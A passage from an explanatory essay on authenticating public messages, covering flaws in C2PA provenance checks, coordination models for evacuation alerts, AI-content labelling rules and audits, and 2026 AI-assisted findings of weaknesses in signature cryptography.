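Even when the record survives, users may not see it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, follows one AI-generated picture from February 2026 across several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok showed an AI label only after a user opted in.

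The checking tools also have serious faults. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google Pixel phone, and the checking tool did not detect the change. A forger could use the same method to make a real photo of a broken bridge appear to have been taken in Lancaster.

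Genuine files can also fail the check. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA isn't yet fit for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence, but they think it could be if its designers fixed the faults. A few of their suggestions had already gone into the Pixel and the January 2026 version of the standard.

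### Knowing that others have checked

Suppose the city posts a signed evacuation notice online. The resident checks the signature and is certain the notice is real, but she still needs to be two-thirds sure that the driver will come. There is a 90% chance that the notice reaches him with its signature intact, a 90% chance that his app then shows it, and an 80% chance that he knows what it means and accepts it. Multiplied together, these give 65%, which is just under two-thirds, so she stays at home.

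Each of those steps looks fairly reliable, and a survey would find that most people accepted the signature. But she can't see him checking. If every phone rejected unsigned alerts automatically and everyone knew this, she would no longer have to wonder whether he had looked for an icon or understood it. If the only remaining risk were the 10% chance that the alert didn't reach him, going would be worth 0.7 to her.

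A fixed, well-known channel helps for a similar reason. If the city always announces evacuations through the same phone alert and web page, the resident knows where the driver will look. Forgers can still publish many other notices, but she doesn't have to guess which ones he has read.

Rehearsals can give people evidence about one another. Suppose the resident is 60% sure that a driver will come, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had seen six out of ten drivers turn up. If nine out of ten drivers arrive at a public drill, she has in effect seen 15 out of 20, so her confidence rises to 75% and she will go in a real emergency. If only five arrive, her confidence falls to 55%, and the drill has made things worse. The drivers also have to see the residents turn up.

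Testing the sound of an alert teaches people less than an exercise in which they have to go somewhere, but it does let everyone in a train carriage hear the other phones go off. A regular schedule, such as noon on the first Monday of every month, would also make a test harder to mistake for a warning. That might have helped in November 2026, when people took a rare national test as a sign that a blackout was coming.

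Corrections need the same publicity as the original message, and Hawaii's slow one is a good argument for writing and rehearsing them in advance.

Another approach is to reduce how much people lose if the signal fails, as deposit insurance and trading halts do in finance. A city could put a staffed shelter beside each statue. If that cut the loss from waiting alone from 2 to 0.5, a resident would need to be only one-third sure that the driver will come, instead of two-thirds. The shelter could help the evacuation more than a better signature would, even though it doesn't authenticate the signal.

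### Labels for AI-made content

Another approach is to label what AI has made instead of what is genuine. China has required platforms to label AI content since September 2025. California, South Korea, India and Vietnam have also approved labelling rules.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form. People who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2026 instead. These rules are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect.

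Voluntary labelling before then worked badly. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, on five platforms that had promised to label such material.

| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
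| Instagram (images) | 15 of 105, or 14% |

Four of the five had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. Some failures came from simple mismatches. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI tool marks images as synthetic in a field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't read. In Indicator's tests, saving a video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere was enough to lose the mark. In May, YouTube announced that it would start labelling videos with significant AI use even if the uploader didn't disclose it, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*.

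Labelling only some AI-made content can mislead people about the content without labels. If half the pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels two-thirds of those, a quarter of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-made. At Instagram's labelling rate, that share would be 46%, so a viewer could learn almost nothing from a missing label.

These audits also used tools from companies that had agreed to add marks, but a forger can choose a tool that adds none. Labels therefore seem more useful for helping honest users identify what they are looking at than for protecting an evacuation order.

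### AI and the mathematics behind signatures

A digital signature is only as secure as the mathematical problem that prevents forgery, and AI made progress on several such problems in 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures in a scheme called HAWK-256. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that this affected no system in use because HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard.

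RSA and most other current signatures would fail against a large quantum computer, so governments want to replace them with post-quantum methods. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new American standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations (a 302-digit number) to break the smallest version of ML-DSA.

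CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends systems whose operators can quickly replace one scheme with another. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should speed up the switch to them.

A separate discovery is more worrying for signatures in use now. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography, which did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. A June order had given agencies until 2031 to replace the signatures on their most important systems.

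Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts at first saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

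Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, because the NSA told operators to look for those curves but still allowed RSA and a larger curve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the same alternatives, so its advice might have been the same without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

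### What a forged signature would do

If a forger could sign messages as the health ministry, a fake case count would carry the same proof as a real one, and each person would know that other people's phones had accepted it too. The signature's usefulness for coordination would then help the forger, because people would follow the fake count closely if they expected others to, like the households in the flood model. Once people found out, they would also have reason to doubt the ministry's real messages until it changed its method of signing.

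Official assessments suggest this is unlikely in the near future, at least for ordinary criminals. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said there was "no immediate threat" and that the new discovery would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That should reassure people with bank accounts, but it is less reassuring about the invented pandemic, where the forger was a hostile government. Outsiders also can't check the assessment while the details are secret.

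Replacing a signature method is awkward because a system stays vulnerable until it stops accepting the old one. Suppose 95 of 100 counties sign their alerts with a new method, but phones still accept the old one so that the other five can send alerts. A forger can then use the old method to impersonate any of the 100. But if phones stop accepting the old method before the other five switch, real warnings from those counties won't get through. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (NIST, 2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to change methods while keeping systems secure and running.

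The December warnings were also a shared signal, though not a very clear one. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed the warnings the same day, so engineers could be fairly sure that other engineers had heard. But NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only a short statement a day later and didn't link to it from its home page. Soghoian describes people turning to rumours and guesses on social media, and fears that a rushed switch could bring down important systems. Valsorda and Hurst still agreed on speeding up the planned move, which shows that people can coordinate on an action without agreeing on the reason for it.

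### The costs of certification

Whoever issues certificates gains power over which messages count as genuine. Argentina's government tried to suppress private estimates of inflation in 2011, and a judge stopped it. If platforms had hidden every figure without an official certificate, the government could have achieved much the same result by refusing to certify the estimates. Having several independent certifiers would make this harder, though people might then disagree about which ones to trust.

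Controlling who learns about weaknesses is another kind of power. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the AI companies' research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace weak methods, but it also gives the agency time to exploit them. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

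True reports without signatures may also lose credibility as signatures become common. Suppose half the pictures of a disaster are genuine and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If 10% of the genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture has a 47% chance of being genuine, so the missing signature hardly matters. If 95% are signed, the chance falls to about 5%. A resident who photographs a cracked dam with a phone too old to sign pictures would then find it much harder to get anyone's attention, as would a whistle-blower who removed the signature to stay anonymous. Checking unconfirmed reports, as Network Rail does, would still be worthwhile, because even a 5% chance of a broken dam or bridge is too high to ignore.

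People may also trust a signed message too much. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material has overstated what C2PA can prove. A green tick could easily suggest that a message is true, and someone who believes that may stop looking for a second source. Looking for one protected many people in Hawaii. A plain label such as "sent by Hawaii's emergency agency" would imply less than a tick, and people would know whom to ask if the message looked wrong.
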